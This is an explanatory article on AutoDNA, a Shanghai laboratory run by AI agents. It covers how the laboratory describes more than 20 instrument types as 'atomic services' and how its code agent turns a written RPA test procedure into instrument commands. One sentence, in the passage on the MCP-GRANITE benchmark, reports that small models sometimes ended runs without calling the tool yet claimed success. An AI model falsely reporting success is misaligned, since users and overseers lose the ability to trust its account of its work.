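# AutoDNA's standardized interface for controlling laboratory instruments

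## What AutoDNA is and why laboratory instruments are hard to control together

AutoDNA is a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan the experiments and operate the equipment. Each agent is a language model that has a role, tools and instructions, and works towards a goal in steps. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agents design a procedure, write the code that drives the machines, run it and report the result. The laboratory can synthesize, copy, transcribe and sequence nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). To do this, the agents must operate more than 20 types of equipment that have no common set of commands. The team therefore described what each machine can do in a uniform format, as basic functions called atomic services, which the agents call from their code.

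Two research groups at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built the laboratory. Haibo Chen and Zhaoguo Wang work at the Institute of Parallel and Distributed Systems (IPADS), a computer science group. Chunhai Fan and Fei Wang are DNA chemists. IPADS lists operating systems, distributed systems and databases as its core disciplines. Chen's staff page, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Haibo CHEN*, adds DNA storage and computing to his fields, an interest he shares with the chemists. According to the technology site IT之家, in *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* (2026), the work drew on the DNA Storage Research Center of the university's Zhangjiang Institute for Advanced Study. The centre's news page, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *科研动态*, lists an IPADS design for an exabyte-scale DNA storage device and a review of biological computing by the chemists.

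*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from July 2025, first described the system. *Nature* published the paper in November 2026 under a title that ends in "operations" instead of "engineering", as the citation in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) shows. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), in China Science Daily, dates publication to 4 November and gives the installation a second name, Siyuan No. 1. *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026), on the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, gives the date as 5 November, probably because of time zones. The numbers in the preprint and the *Nature* paper also differ, so readers need the year to interpret a figure about AutoDNA.

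### What a user asks, and which agents answer

In one request in the 2025 preprint, a user asks AutoDNA to design a nucleic acid test using recombinase polymerase amplification (RPA), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA at a constant temperature. The user asks it to record the samples' fluorescence every five minutes and count any sample above 3000 as positive, but does not mention any machines. AutoDNA replies with a list of five positive samples.

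In the preprint, six agents share the work and communicate in ordinary language. Four of them deal with the chemistry. The planner agent (the preprint's Experiment Planner Agent) designs the procedure and coordinates the others. A literature agent searches published papers for the planner, a reagent agent tracks the chemicals in stock, and a hypothesis agent proposes explanations for disappointing results. For example, if a DNA synthesis gives a poor yield, the hypothesis agent may suggest that the enzyme is working inefficiently. The literature agent then looks for likely causes, such as temperature or concentration, and the planner agent revises the procedure.

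The remaining two agents deal with the machines. The code agent (Program Developer Agent) describes the instruments as atomic services and writes the control code. The hardware agent (Hardware Executor and Validator Agent) schedules that code according to which machines are free, runs it, and sends the checked results back to the planner agent, which decides whether another round is worth running. 网易科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal NetEase, describes much the same division of labour in *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), its report on the 2026 paper. In its account, a central planner agent selects and calls the others as the task requires.

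VnExpress reports that the team built AutoDNA on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model; the preprint does not name the model. Such a model has plenty of general knowledge about laboratory equipment, but a person or another piece of software has to supply the details of which machines are on a particular bench in Shanghai and what is currently in them.

### The instruments

Here, an instrument is any laboratory machine that software can control, including the pipettes and robotic arms that serve the other machines. The preprint's drawing of the platform shows ten kinds of equipment. One is a refrigerator that stores the DNA, and the other nine do the following.

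| Instrument | What it does |
|---|---|
| Thermal cycler | Takes small tubes through set temperatures for set times, chiefly to copy DNA |
| Heater | Holds tubes at one temperature |
| Heater-shaker | Warms a liquid while shaking it, so that the reagents stay mixed |
| Fluorometer | Shines light on a sample and measures the glow that comes back, often a sign of how much DNA is present |
| Centrifuge | Spins tubes to drive liquid or solids to the bottom |
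| Magnetic rack | Pulls magnetic beads, with DNA attached, to the side of a tube so that a pipette can remove the liquid |
| Sequencer | Reads the order of the bases in a DNA strand |
| Pipette | Draws up, dispenses and mixes measured volumes of liquid |
| Robotic arm | Carries tubes from one machine to another and closes their lids |

A molecular biologist uses most of these instruments in an ordinary week. The difficulty is how often a sample has to move between them. The RPA test is about as simple as such work gets, and it still needs a pipette, an arm, a thermal cycler and a fluorometer. In the 2026 version that 网易科技 describes, the system takes a first fluorescence reading and then runs five rounds, each consisting of five minutes at 39 °C and another reading. If incubation and measurement use separate machines, as in the preprint, the arm has to make ten trips between them after the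 first reading. Each time, it has to deliver the tubes to the right place at the right time.

### Why the machines do not work together by default

Laboratories buy equipment from many makers, and each maker writes control software for its own product, usually assuming that a person will be standing in front of it. According to 网易科技, every instrument has its own control method and operating interface, so AutoDNA would be complicated to develop and extend if its agents had to handle the low-level details of each one. The same report cites James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who wrote the commentary that *Nature* printed with the paper. Zou says that differences between manufacturers' programming interfaces make it hard to move an automated procedure from one laboratory to another.

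Suppose a heater and a thermal cycler can both keep a tube at 39 °C. The heater takes one instruction, a target temperature, and stays there until it receives another. The thermal cycler needs a complete program with temperatures, durations and a number of repeats, and it stops when the program ends. Code written for the heater would not work on the thermal cycler, even though the chemistry in the tube would be the same in either machine.

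Instruments also differ in how they report results. One fluorometer might return just a number for each sample, while another returns a spreadsheet with a header and its own position labels. Even if both return just numbers, the numbers may not be comparable. The preprint reports fluorescence in arbitrary units, as is common, so the user's threshold of 3000 is meaningful only on the scale of the instrument that took the reading.

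A machine's report of its state, the condition it is in at a given moment, can also be ambiguous. "Ready" might mean that a heating block has reached its temperature, or only that the machine is on and waiting for a command. Some facts that matter to the experiment may not appear in any machine's status. A basic thermal cycler has no record of whether the arm has put tubes in it, and a fluorometer can produce a reading for an empty position. A technician can check these things by looking, but software that coordinates the machines has to keep its own record of where everything is.

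### Drivers, programming interfaces and hardware abstraction

Computer engineers faced a similar problem decades ago with disks, printers and keyboards, and the terms used to describe the solution come from their work. A driver is the low-level software that sends a device the commands defined by its manufacturer. A programming interface is the set of functions that one piece of software offers to another. It specifies each function's name, what the caller must supply and what the function returns. Hardware abstraction is a software layer that hides the differences between devices behind a single set of functions.

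The operating system is the standard example. A word processor calls the same function to save a file whether the disk stores data magnetically or in flash memory. The operating system passes the request to the right driver, so the word processor's programmer doesn't need to know which disk the machine has. Xia's *Introduction & 8 Important Problems in Modern Operating Systems*, a set of course slides from the AutoDNA team's institute, describes an operating system from the programmer's point of view as a set of such functions, usually related to hardware. Researchers who teach this material would naturally compare a bench of incompatible instruments to a computer without an operating system.

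AutoDNA's atomic services play the same role as the operating system's functions. In the preprint's example, the code agent reduces a thermal cycler to two services, one that sets the temperature and one that starts the reaction. Unlike operating-system functions, which serve human programmers who can consult a manual or ask a colleague, these services are for a language model, so each comes with a description in ordinary language. 网易科技 accordingly calls the system a hardware abstraction layer optimized for AI. Drivers are still needed to convert "set the temperature" into the signals that a given machine accepts, but the preprint gives little detail about that lower level.

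Arithmetic shows why a uniform layer is attractive. Among *n* instruments there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. The preprint's largest experiment, which stored a sentence in DNA and read it back, used 25 instruments, and 25 × 24 / 2 = 300. A laboratory that wrote a separate link for every pair would need 300 of them, against 25 descriptions in a common form. A 26th instrument would require 25 more links, or one more description. At 50 instruments the figures are 1,225 and 50. Nor are the pairs merely theoretical here, since according to Wu and colleagues the pipettes and arms can transfer reagents between any two instruments on the platform.

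This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the uniform form, because few laboratories would connect every machine to every other. A central program usually commands them all and needs only one connection per instrument. But if 40 procedures contain one maker's heater commands, a laboratory that replaces the heater has to correct all 40. With a layer between the procedures and the instruments, the laboratory changes the heater's description and driver, and the procedures can stay as they are if the new heater offers the same functions.

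The figure of 25 is the preprint's count of instruments in that one experiment; elsewhere the same preprint gives "over 20 instruments". Reports of the 2026 paper, including EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026), give more than 20 *types*. This is a different quantity, because two identical pipettes are two instruments but one type, and they can share a description. The preprint's drawing shows only ten kinds of equipment, so the 25 instruments probably include either duplicates or kinds that the drawing omits.

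江 reports that the team also fitted the platform with control terminals that run an actual operating system, OpenHarmony. The OpenAtom Foundation's *OpenHarmony Project* describes it as an open-source, distributed operating system framework for smart devices. A profile under the heading *Information Sciences* credits Chen with founding the OpenHarmony community's technical steering committee and serving as its first chairman. 江 does not explain what the terminals control or suggest that the atomic services depend on them.

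### "Add-on" AI and the "AI-native" design

Laboratories used robots and AI together before AutoDNA, and the AutoDNA team contrasts its work with theirs. Wu and colleagues call the usual arrangement an "add-on" architecture, in which machine-learning models supplement a laboratory's existing automated hardware. Scientists still configure the instruments, set the procedure and devise the rules for improving it. The preprint's example is a mobile-robot platform for organic chemistry by Dai and colleagues, which the team describes as carrying out simple experiments by predefined procedures. According to IT之家, AI in such laboratories typically helps with literature search, drafting plans and data analysis. A model can speed up each of these tasks without information about the whole experiment. In remarks carried by VnExpress, Chen also said that many current systems still need experts to configure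 the equipment, with AI handling only part of the process.

The team calls its alternative "AI-native", meaning that it designed the models, the experiments and the instruments' interfaces together, so that the agents can check what each machine can do as they plan and change the plan when a result or a busy machine requires it. The case for this is strongest in molecular biology. A chemistry platform with one fixed sequence and one quantity to maximize can work with instruments that an expert set up in advance, but nucleic acid work involves many machines and often several goals at once, such as yield, time and cost, so an expert cannot easily foresee every combination the agents might try.

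The team calls other people's systems "add-ons", a term the builders of those systems might well object to. The team's point about equipment has some outside support. According to VnExpress, Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer in Raleigh, North Carolina, told reporters that AutoDNA stood out for its degree of automation and for how easily it integrates many different kinds of device.

The contrast in human preparation is less sharp. Turner points out in his discussion of the 2026 paper that people built and configured this laboratory too. They also prepared reagents, restocked supplies and stepped in after a few equipment failures. So an "AI-native" laboratory can still involve experts in setting up the instruments. The preprint's more specific claim is that nobody has to model the instruments or write their control code by hand, because the code agent does both from the machines' technical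 documentation.

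## Atomic services, the uniform description of each instrument

AutoDNA represents each atomic service, one basic function of one instrument, as a Python object. The object combines a plain-language description of the function with a form that a program can call, so the code agent learns, as 江 puts it, what each device can do and how to call it.

A Python object is a named bundle of data and functions. Wu and colleagues write that each atomic service is one such object, but the sample code in their 2025 preprint calls the services as functions of a larger object that stands for the whole instrument, as in `thermal_cycler.set_temp(39)`. Here `thermal_cycler` is the instrument, `set_temp` is the service, and `39` is an argument, a value that the caller supplies. A service can be both a function and an object because Python treats every function as an object and lets a programmer attach a text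 description to it.

"Atomic" means here that the agents treat the function as a single unit and ignore the motions inside it. Database engineers use the word more strictly, for an operation that either finishes completely or leaves everything as it was. No laboratory service can meet that definition. If a pipette stops halfway through a transfer, for example, some of the liquid is already in the new tube.

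### From the manual to the object

The code agent starts from documents written for people. Wu and colleagues call them technical documentation, and 网易科技, reporting on the 2026 paper, mentions manuals and user guides. The agent extracts the instrument's functions from the text and writes them as objects. It also uses the documents to check code and correct errors.

The extraction requires considerable judgment. A typical thermal cycler manual covers unpacking, cleaning, warning lights and touch-screen menus as well as heating. The agent has to pick out the functions that an experiment needs, name each one, decide which values the caller must supply, and describe the function so that a language model planning an experiment will recognize when to use it.

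In the preprint, Wu and colleagues state that the code agent validates "code integrity" and uses the instrument documentation to correct errors, but they do not say whether it does this for the atomic services, the experiment programs that call them, or both. The only correction they describe is in an experiment program. An error in a service would do more damage, because every program that calls the service would repeat it.

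Checking against the manual can expose a misread temperature range, but not a mistake in the manual or a manual for the wrong version of the machine. In *LAP*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to Coscientist, an earlier chemistry system in which a language model reads the vendor's documentation for each new instrument. They argue that its success depends on how good that documentation is. AutoDNA's method also depends on the documentation, but a person can inspect a written service and correct it once for all later experiments.

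### Two examples: the thermal cycler and the pipette

The thermal cycler has two services, `set_temp` and `start`. In the preprint's sample program for the RPA test, the code agent calls `set_temp(39)` to set the temperature to 39 °C, then calls `start(5)`. The 5 must be a time in minutes, because the user had asked for a reading every five minutes. The agent does not have to write the machine's own heating program. Presumably the underlying software turns the two calls into a single-step program.

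For the pipette, 网易科技 gives the two services as transfer and mix. The preprint's sample code has `pipette.move` and `pipette.mix`, so the team seems to have renamed the first one, or the figure simplifies it. (The figure probably does simplify in places: it shows the arm closing lids with `cap_tube`, while the preprint's text calls the same operation `capTubeGroup`.)

To transfer liquid, the pipette normally picks up a clean tip, moves to the source tube, lowers the tip below the surface, draws up the liquid, moves to the destination, dispenses the liquid and throws the tip away. Mixing usually means drawing up and dispensing the same liquid several times. The virus test in the 2026 paper, as described by 网易科技, uses 42 microlitres of buffer, 5 of sample and 3 of activator. With a transfer service, the agent can express each addition as a source, a destination and a volume. It may not need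 to choose the exact tube position. In the preprint's account of parallel experiments, the code agent specifies only which reagents to transfer, and the hardware agent assigns them to places in a rack.

The team's published examples do not include the full text of a service, so the following object is an illustrative reconstruction. Only the names `set_temp` and `start` come from the preprint.

```python
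# Illustrative reconstruction, not AutoDNA's own code
class ThermalCycler:
    """Holds small tubes at a chosen temperature for a chosen time."""

    def set_temp(self, celsius):
        """Set the target temperature in degrees Celsius (4 to 99).
        This does not start the timer. Call start() next."""
        if not 4 <= celsius <= 99:
            raise ValueError("Choose a temperature from 4 to 99 °C")
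        self.driver.write_target(celsius)

    def start(self, minutes):
        """Hold the tubes at the target temperature for this many minutes.
        Before: closed tubes are in the block; set_temp() has run.
        After: the tubes are still in the block."""
        self.driver.run(minutes)
```

The text between triple quotation marks is the description for the language model. The line that begins with `if` stops the program when the temperature is out of range, whether or not the model followed the description. The lines that contain `driver` pass the request to the machine's driver.

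### What a description has to include

To run an instrument safely, the caller needs not only a name and a sentence of explanation but also the units of every value, the machine's operating limits, the preconditions (what must be true before the call) and the effects (what will be true afterwards). Factory engineers have worked on this for years, calling it capability modelling. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) explains that in this field, a capability specifies a function without referring to a particular machine, and a skill is the executable version. Planning software needs only the capability's preconditions and effects to work out which functions to use and in what order.

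The public evidence on AutoDNA covers these four kinds of information unevenly.

| Information | Thermal cycler example | Evidence from AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 39 is in degrees Celsius, 5 in minutes | The sample calls in the 2025 preprint contain bare numbers |
| Limits | Lowest and highest temperature of the block | No published limits, but the 2026 system checks instrument settings in simulation, according to 网易科技 |
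| Preconditions | Closed tubes are in the block | Wu and colleagues credit the "instrument operation descriptions" with helping the code agent notice that a program would run machines on empty wells |
| Effects | The liquid has spent five minutes at 39 °C | Each service has an ordinary-language description, but the wording is unpublished |

The entry on preconditions is at most suggestive. A description may have stated that the wells must contain liquid, or the model may have inferred this from general knowledge of chemistry. The model evidently inferred a step this way in another case, when it had the arm close the tubes before incubation without being asked.

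A manufacturing experiment illustrates where such information can go. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) replaced formal capability models with commented functions much like the object above, and offered them to a language model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting such models to outside tools. They put units in the comments. A limit, such as a maximum drill diameter of 50, could go into the code as a check that returns an error. Rules about order, such as "use this only after that function", had to stay in the text for the model to interpret, because no single function can check them.

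Vieira da Silva and colleagues tested this on real equipment with three functions: looking up a drilling speed, drilling, and sending a mobile robot to carry the workpiece. Claude Sonnet 4 completed all four test scenarios. In one, the user asked for "stainless steel", but the lookup failed because the table listed only "stainless", so the model tried again with the shorter word. Such a guess is harmless in a table lookup, but a wrong guess between two similarly named buffers when pipetting would ruin the sample. The test was also small, and the team calls reliability an open challenge.

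Zhu and colleagues think that text and a list of arguments are not enough to describe the functions of a laboratory instrument. They designed a protocol between agents and instruments, which nobody had implemented when they published it in June 2026. It adds further entries for each function, such as its expected duration, whether its effect is reversible, how hazardous it is and which interlocks apply (safety mechanisms that block an operation, for example while a door is open). The instrument's description also refers to its latest calibration. In their example, an X-ray machine accepts a starting angle between 5 and 120 degrees, has a power limit of 2.2 kilowatts and has interlocks on its shutter and door.

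The AutoDNA paper goes too far in claiming that an MCP tool description cannot express any of an instrument's physical properties, since Vieira da Silva and colleagues put units, limits and ordering rules in theirs. The better argument is that ordinary software can read a separate interlock entry and block a command that violates it, whereas a language model may overlook "keep the door closed" in a paragraph of text. AutoDNA's published descriptions do not show which information the software enforces and which it leaves to the model.

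### Drivers, tool calls and chemical recipes

Atomic services sit above the drivers, which can differ widely between machines. A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, has 28 devices of 16 types. Zhu and colleagues report that each type needed a hand-coded adapter, which used one of several communication methods, from serial cables to web requests. *UniLabOS* (2025), another system that its developers compare to an operating system, keeps drivers in a separate component beneath its uniform description of laboratory equipment.

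Atomic services also resemble the tools that many AI applications offer to language models. A tool, too, has a name, a description and a list of arguments. In the usual procedure, which *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes, the model writes a request in a fixed format. A program called a harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then decides on its next request. AutoDNA's code agent instead writes a program containing many calls.

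One round of the RPA test in the preprint's sample program takes five calls: set the temperature, start the incubation, move the tubes, read the fluorescence and move the tubes back. The five rounds of the 2026 version would take 25 calls. With individual tool calls, the system would have to consult the model up to 25 times, and the model could make a mistake each time. With a program, the agent writes the five lines once and puts them in a loop.

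The disadvantage of a program is that the model does not see each result before the next action, unless the program stops to query it. Individual calls also make it easier for a person to intervene between actions. *NIMO Controller* (2026), a system for running automated laboratories, supports both approaches. Its agent normally asks the user to approve each tool call, though the user can switch this off. For a task with several steps, the agent can also generate a complete workflow.

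The Chemical Description Language (XDL) of the Chemputer, a robotic system for chemical synthesis, gives chemists a uniform way to describe the recipe instead of the machine. *ReFF* (2024), a paper on how faithfully language models keep to set formats, gives the three required sections of an XDL file. The hardware section declares virtual vessels instead of naming the actual flasks on a given bench, the reagents section lists the chemicals, and the procedure section sets out the steps in order.

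A program called the Chempiler supplies that connection. It uses a graph of the platform's parts and how they connect to translate the recipe in the XDL file into commands for that platform. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) compares the result to a computer's machine code. Different platforms, including one built around an Opentrons pipetting robot, can therefore run the same recipe if they have the necessary equipment. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) points out, for example, that a recipe with an evaporation step needs a machine that can evaporate.

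An XDL file describes what should happen to the chemicals, whereas an atomic service describes what a machine can do. AutoDNA's nearest equivalent to an XDL file is the procedure that the planner agent writes in ordinary language, such as "mix, incubate, measure fluorescence every five minutes". The code agent takes the place of the Chempiler and translates this procedure into commands that the atomic services supply. Ordinary language makes the procedure easier to write, since writing in a formal language often takes coding expertise. But a language model may translate the same sentence differently each time, whereas the Chempiler follows fixed rules.

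A laboratory could use both kinds of description. The robotics project in *Chemistry Lab Automation via Constrained Task and Motion Planning* (2022) converted an XDL procedure into goals for a planning program, which chose from a separate set of robot skills. A formal recipe can also be flexible. Wu and colleagues list the Chemputer work among systems with fixed workflows, but its developers have since added conditional steps to XDL that let a procedure branch according to a result.

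### How much one service should do

Whoever defines the services must decide how much each function does. If AutoDNA described each pipette motion as a separate function, the code agent would need six or seven calls for every transfer and could omit the tip change between samples. A service called `run_rpa_test` would avoid such mistakes, but the agent could no longer change the temperature, lengthen the incubation or use a different machine for one step.

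If AutoDNA had offered DNA synthesis as one large service, `synthesize_dna`, with a fixed recipe, the agents could not have made the changes they tested in the preprint. They raised the yield by changing the washing buffer, adding a surfactant and increasing the concentrations of several reagents. They then tried a shorter incubation and stopped when the yield fell. The service's designer could have added an argument for each change, but only for changes anticipated in advance, and the team wanted the agents to explore options that experts might overlook.

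Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, tested the effect of tool size directly. In each of nine settings, including robotics, warehouses and smart homes, they packaged the same functions as eight to ten single-purpose tools, as four broader tools, as two, and as one tool that did everything. Nine small language models attempted 81 tasks with each version. In one task, a user asks for a night security routine in a house. The correct solution takes eight calls with the single-purpose tools and three with the four broader ones.

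The models completed 36% of tasks with one tool, 42% with two, 49% with four, and 42% with eight to ten. Four tools did better mostly because the models filled in the arguments more accurately. They supplied 40% of the required values correctly with four tools, against 20% with single-purpose tools. With a single all-purpose tool, they ended 28% of runs without calling it, and sometimes still reported success.

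In a laboratory, a service's argument is a volume, a temperature or a time, so this result supports services of moderate size, like transfer and mix. It does not support a particular number of services for AutoDNA, because the simulated devices gave fixed replies, the models called tools one by one instead of writing programs, and all of them were far less capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model AutoDNA reports using. AutoDNA also offers many more functions. Two services for each of 20 types of equipment would make 40, although the code agent may be given only those for the available instruments.

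The thermal cycler's services may each do too little for a common job, copying DNA. The usual method repeats a cycle of two or three temperatures about 30 times. With three temperatures, a program that used only `set_temp` and `start` would make 3 × 30 × 2 = 180 calls, and any delay between calls would lengthen the time at each temperature. A third service that accepted the whole cycle would need only one call. The preprint's DNA storage experiment includes a copying step in the thermal cycler, but Wu and colleagues do not explain how the agent programs it.

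Averages from the storage experiment suggest that a typical atomic service is closer in scale to a transfer or an incubation than to a single motor movement. The preprint counts each call of an atomic service as one step and reports 9,365 steps in 162.9 hours, or one every 63 seconds on average. The 2026 run had 11,382 hardware operations in about 203.5 hours, according to 网易科技, or one every 64 seconds. These averages are only a rough guide, because some calls take seconds and others much longer, and several machines can run at once.

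A system can use both single actions and packaged sequences. *CIPO* (2026) describes a training method in which a language model learns to choose between the two at each point in a task. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) packaged actions in their automated chemistry laboratory because their agent was too slow when it reasoned about every movement. Once the agent had found a reliable way to handle a plate, it saved the sequence as a script that could run without the model, and the model took over again only when something unexpected happened. AutoDNA similarly packages whole procedures. After the agents had worked out how to synthesize DNA, the team archived the procedure so that they could retrieve it for the storage experiment. The small services remained available for experiments that needed a different procedure.

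### How much people had to set up

Wu and colleagues claim to have eliminated "manual instrument modeling or control code development," while Turner points out that people built and configured the laboratory. These statements mostly concern different work, so they conflict less than they seem to.

The preprint's claim covers writing descriptions and control code, and the savings in both are real. Vieira da Silva and colleagues describe formal modelling of machine functions as laborious, error-prone and dependent on specialist knowledge. Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2026), in *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, provide independent evidence that language models can write control code. They used ChatGPT to write the scripts for an optical instrument that works as either a single-pixel camera or a scanning microscope, a job that would otherwise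 take considerable programming skill.

Turner's point covers the physical laboratory and its upkeep. People had to choose, install and connect the machines, and place them where the arms could reach. During the 2026 storage run, according to 网易科技, people mainly cleared away waste and refilled reagents and supplies when the system reminded them. None of this is instrument modelling in the preprint's sense, but "configured" could also include work on the software.

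Neither account clearly covers the drivers. A manual might state that a thermal cycler can hold 39 °C without giving a command that a computer could use to request it, and some instruments have no remote control. In such cases, the code agent could describe a function correctly but could not call it until a person or another program supplied the connection. Wu and colleagues do not say who wrote AutoDNA's drivers, or whether "control code" includes them.

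Bai and colleagues were more specific, reporting that users gave the agents photographs of the laboratory, model numbers where they had them, and the network addresses at which software could reach the devices. In the main laboratory, each instrument already had a web interface with a status report, a machine-readable list of commands, and documentation of its functions and valid input ranges. Much of what an atomic service contains therefore existed before the agent began.

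Their agents still added a lot to this, including a missing control for the robotic arm's joints and a method of loading plates into an instrument designed for manual use. On a second platform, an agent produced a simulated copy of the apparatus and a model of its 28 liquid channels in about 90 minutes. But an operator had to help determine how deep a needle should go into a vial, because the cameras could not show it. Some devices also failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell failure from success. Careful reading could not have put those facts into a description, because they depended on the particular bench and machines.

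AutoDNA's machines must have had similar peculiarities, and its robotic arms needed exact positions for every rack and lid. Neither the preprint nor the press reports of the 2026 paper explain how the system obtained those positions. They also don't give the total number of atomic services or how many descriptions people had to correct. The most useful missing figure is how long a person takes to add one new type of instrument, from unpacking it to the first successful call. A short time would support the preprint's claim even if people still did all the wiring, but if the drivers took weeks of work, the code agent would be doing a fairly small share of the job.

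## Turning a written procedure into instrument commands

In the 2025 preprint, Wu and colleagues use a nucleic acid test to show how the code agent turns a procedure in ordinary language into a program that calls atomic services. They also had the agent attempt the same task without the services. The test is easy to follow because the chemistry is short and uses only four kinds of instrument.

### The test and its settings

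Recombinase polymerase amplification (RPA) can copy DNA at a constant temperature because proteins called recombinases guide short primers to the matching sequence in double-stranded DNA. A polymerase then extends the primers into new copies (*DNA Detection Using Recombination Proteins*, 2006). A fluorescent probe glows more brightly as the copies accumulate, so the reading from a positive sample rises during the test.

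网易科技 reports that, in the 2026 paper, AutoDNA used a commercial kit to test for African swine fever virus, which infects pigs. Forty-two microlitres of buffer dissolve the kit's freeze-dried powder, then 5 microlitres of sample and 3 of activator start the reaction, bringing its volume to 50 microlitres. The system takes one reading immediately and one more for each of five 5-minute rounds at 39 °C, giving six readings over 25 minutes.

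These numbers are typical for RPA. *Development of a field-deployable RPA-CRISPR/Cas12a assay for the detection of Cyclospora cayetanensis* (2025) describes a test for an intestinal parasite in which the technician combines 42.5 microlitres of buffer, primers and water with 5 microlitres of DNA and 2.5 microlitres of magnesium acetate, and keeps the tube at 37 °C for 25 minutes. The magnesium acetate triggers the reaction and is probably AutoDNA's activator too. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of RR-TB GoldDx and Hr-TB GoldDx* (2026) describes a tuberculosis test in which one of the reactions runs in a thermal cycler at 39 °C for 20 minutes. The training data of a language model with broad scientific knowledge would have included many such recipes.

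### From three steps to a program

The planner agent wrote a procedure of three steps: mix the reagents, incubate them and measure the fluorescence. It did not call the literature agent because the protocol is simple. The code agent then had to fill in the missing details from the user's request and its own knowledge of chemistry.

| Planner's step | What the step leaves out | Instruments and calls in the preprint's sample code |
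|---|---|---|
| Mix | Volumes, and the order of the additions | Pipette: `move`, `mix` |
| Incubate | Temperature, time, the choice of instrument, and whether the tubes need lids | Arm: `cap_tube`; thermal cycler: `set_temp(39)`, `start(5)` |
| Measure fluorescence | How often to read, and how to get the tubes there and back | Arm: a move in each direction; fluorometer: a reading |

The order of the calls matters as much as the choice of calls. The activator has to go in last because the reaction starts when it touches the other ingredients. The lids have to stay open until then and close before the incubation. If a pipette adds the activator to eight tubes one after another, the reactions start at slightly different times. In the *Cyclospora* protocol, the technician avoids this by putting a drop of magnesium acetate on the inside of each lid, closing the tubes, and spinning them briefly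 to bring the drops into the liquid. AutoDNA has a pipette that fills several tubes at once, which could achieve much the same effect.

The instruction "incubate" can also omit a step. In the tuberculosis protocol, the technician takes the tubes out after four minutes, shakes them gently and spins them for ten seconds before returning them to the heat. 网易科技 mentions no such interruption in AutoDNA's test, and the kit may not require one. But if a kit did require one and the planner agent wrote only "incubate", the code agent would need another source for the missing steps. Without them, the test could be less sensitive than it should be, even if every command in the program were valid.

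### With and without the abstractions

Wu and colleagues compared the code agent's output with and without the hardware abstractions. Without them, the agent wrote only generic pseudocode, which a person can read but no instrument can run. Such pseudocode might contain a line like `incubate(samples, 39, 5)`, with nothing to connect `incubate` to a machine. With the abstractions, the agent wrote executable code for all four kinds of instrument, and AutoDNA used it to run the test.

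In the comparison, the agent without abstractions had no instrument commands to use, so it could do little better than write pseudocode. The result shows that the code agent needs a list of commands and can use the one AutoDNA provides, but not whether atomic services are a better list than some other one.

Testing two more versions would have helped. In one, the agent would get each maker's own programming documentation and no atomic services. In the other, it would get the same functions without their ordinary-language descriptions. If the second agent did just as well, that would suggest it was relying mostly on the function names, and that the descriptions, which are the distinctive part of AutoDNA's design, matter less than the team supposes.

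In the preprint, Wu and colleagues report a single demonstration, on a protocol they chose partly for its simplicity, and give no success rate over repeated attempts or over many tasks. Even on this protocol, the code agent's program initially lacked a reagent transfer, which the agent found and added before the run.

In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) tested 20 configurations of an agent system that writes procedures for the Big Kahuna, a liquid-handling robot. The configurations differed in the language model, the number of agents, the use of calculation tools and how the system checked its own work. For five experiments of increasing complexity, the team compared each procedure with an expert's version, looking at both the steps and what would end up in each vial.

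The choice of model mattered most. Models trained to reason before answering cut errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. Panapitiya and colleagues did not vary the instrument interface, so their result is not evidence against atomic services. But it suggests that a capable model may account for a good part of AutoDNA's performance, and that a fair test of the interface would have to hold the model fixed.

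Like the Chemputer, AutoLabs uses fixed rules for the last part of the conversion. Its language model writes structured steps in nearly ordinary English, and conventional software translates most of them into the robot's file format. The team split the work this way because the rules always produced a correct file from the structured steps, while a language model might not.

### The tube-capping step

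AutoDNA's code agent added a call to the arm's lid-closing service before the incubation, although nobody had asked it to close the tubes. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model recognized that RPA implicitly requires a closed tube to prevent evaporation, and could reason about which instrument would close it.

The agent at least combined information from two places. The planner's three steps did not mention lids, and the description of the arm presumably did not mention RPA, so to write the call, the agent had to connect the need for a closed tube with an available function. This is useful in a laboratory because people who write procedures leave out many steps that any colleague would do anyway. It is also a reason to include small services such as lid closing, even where no procedure mentions them.

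The example is weaker evidence of understanding. RPA protocols ordinarily include an instruction to close the lid, and the *Cyclospora* protocol states it explicitly, so a model trained on enough of them could add the step from memory without reasoning about evaporation. The list of services may also have prompted the step, because it included a function for closing tubes.

A better test would include a procedure in which closing the tube is a mistake, such as one where the pipette has to add another reagent halfway through the incubation. An agent that reasoned about the purpose of the lid would leave it open or arrange to open it again, while one that had only learned to close lids before incubation would close it, and the pipette would hit the lid. Wu and colleagues don't report a test of this kind, or how often the agent included the lid step when it wrote the program again.

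Other teams prefer to give the model explicit rules rather than rely on it to infer them. The standing instructions for AutoLabs, for example, tell the model to cap volatile solvents and follow other good practice, such as adding solids before liquids. Writing the capping rule down is less impressive as a demonstration, but wise for a laboratory that has already lost samples to evaporation.

### Eight samples, by robot and by hand

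In the preprint, AutoDNA tested eight samples and classified five as positive. Wu and colleagues tested the same samples by hand and found the same five positive. They describe the fluorescence values from the two methods as "statistically equivalent".

The agreement is encouraging, but eight samples are few. Suppose the robot and a technician would in the long run agree on only 69% of samples. They would still agree on all eight in about one experiment out of twenty, since

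$$0.69^8 \approx 0.05.$$

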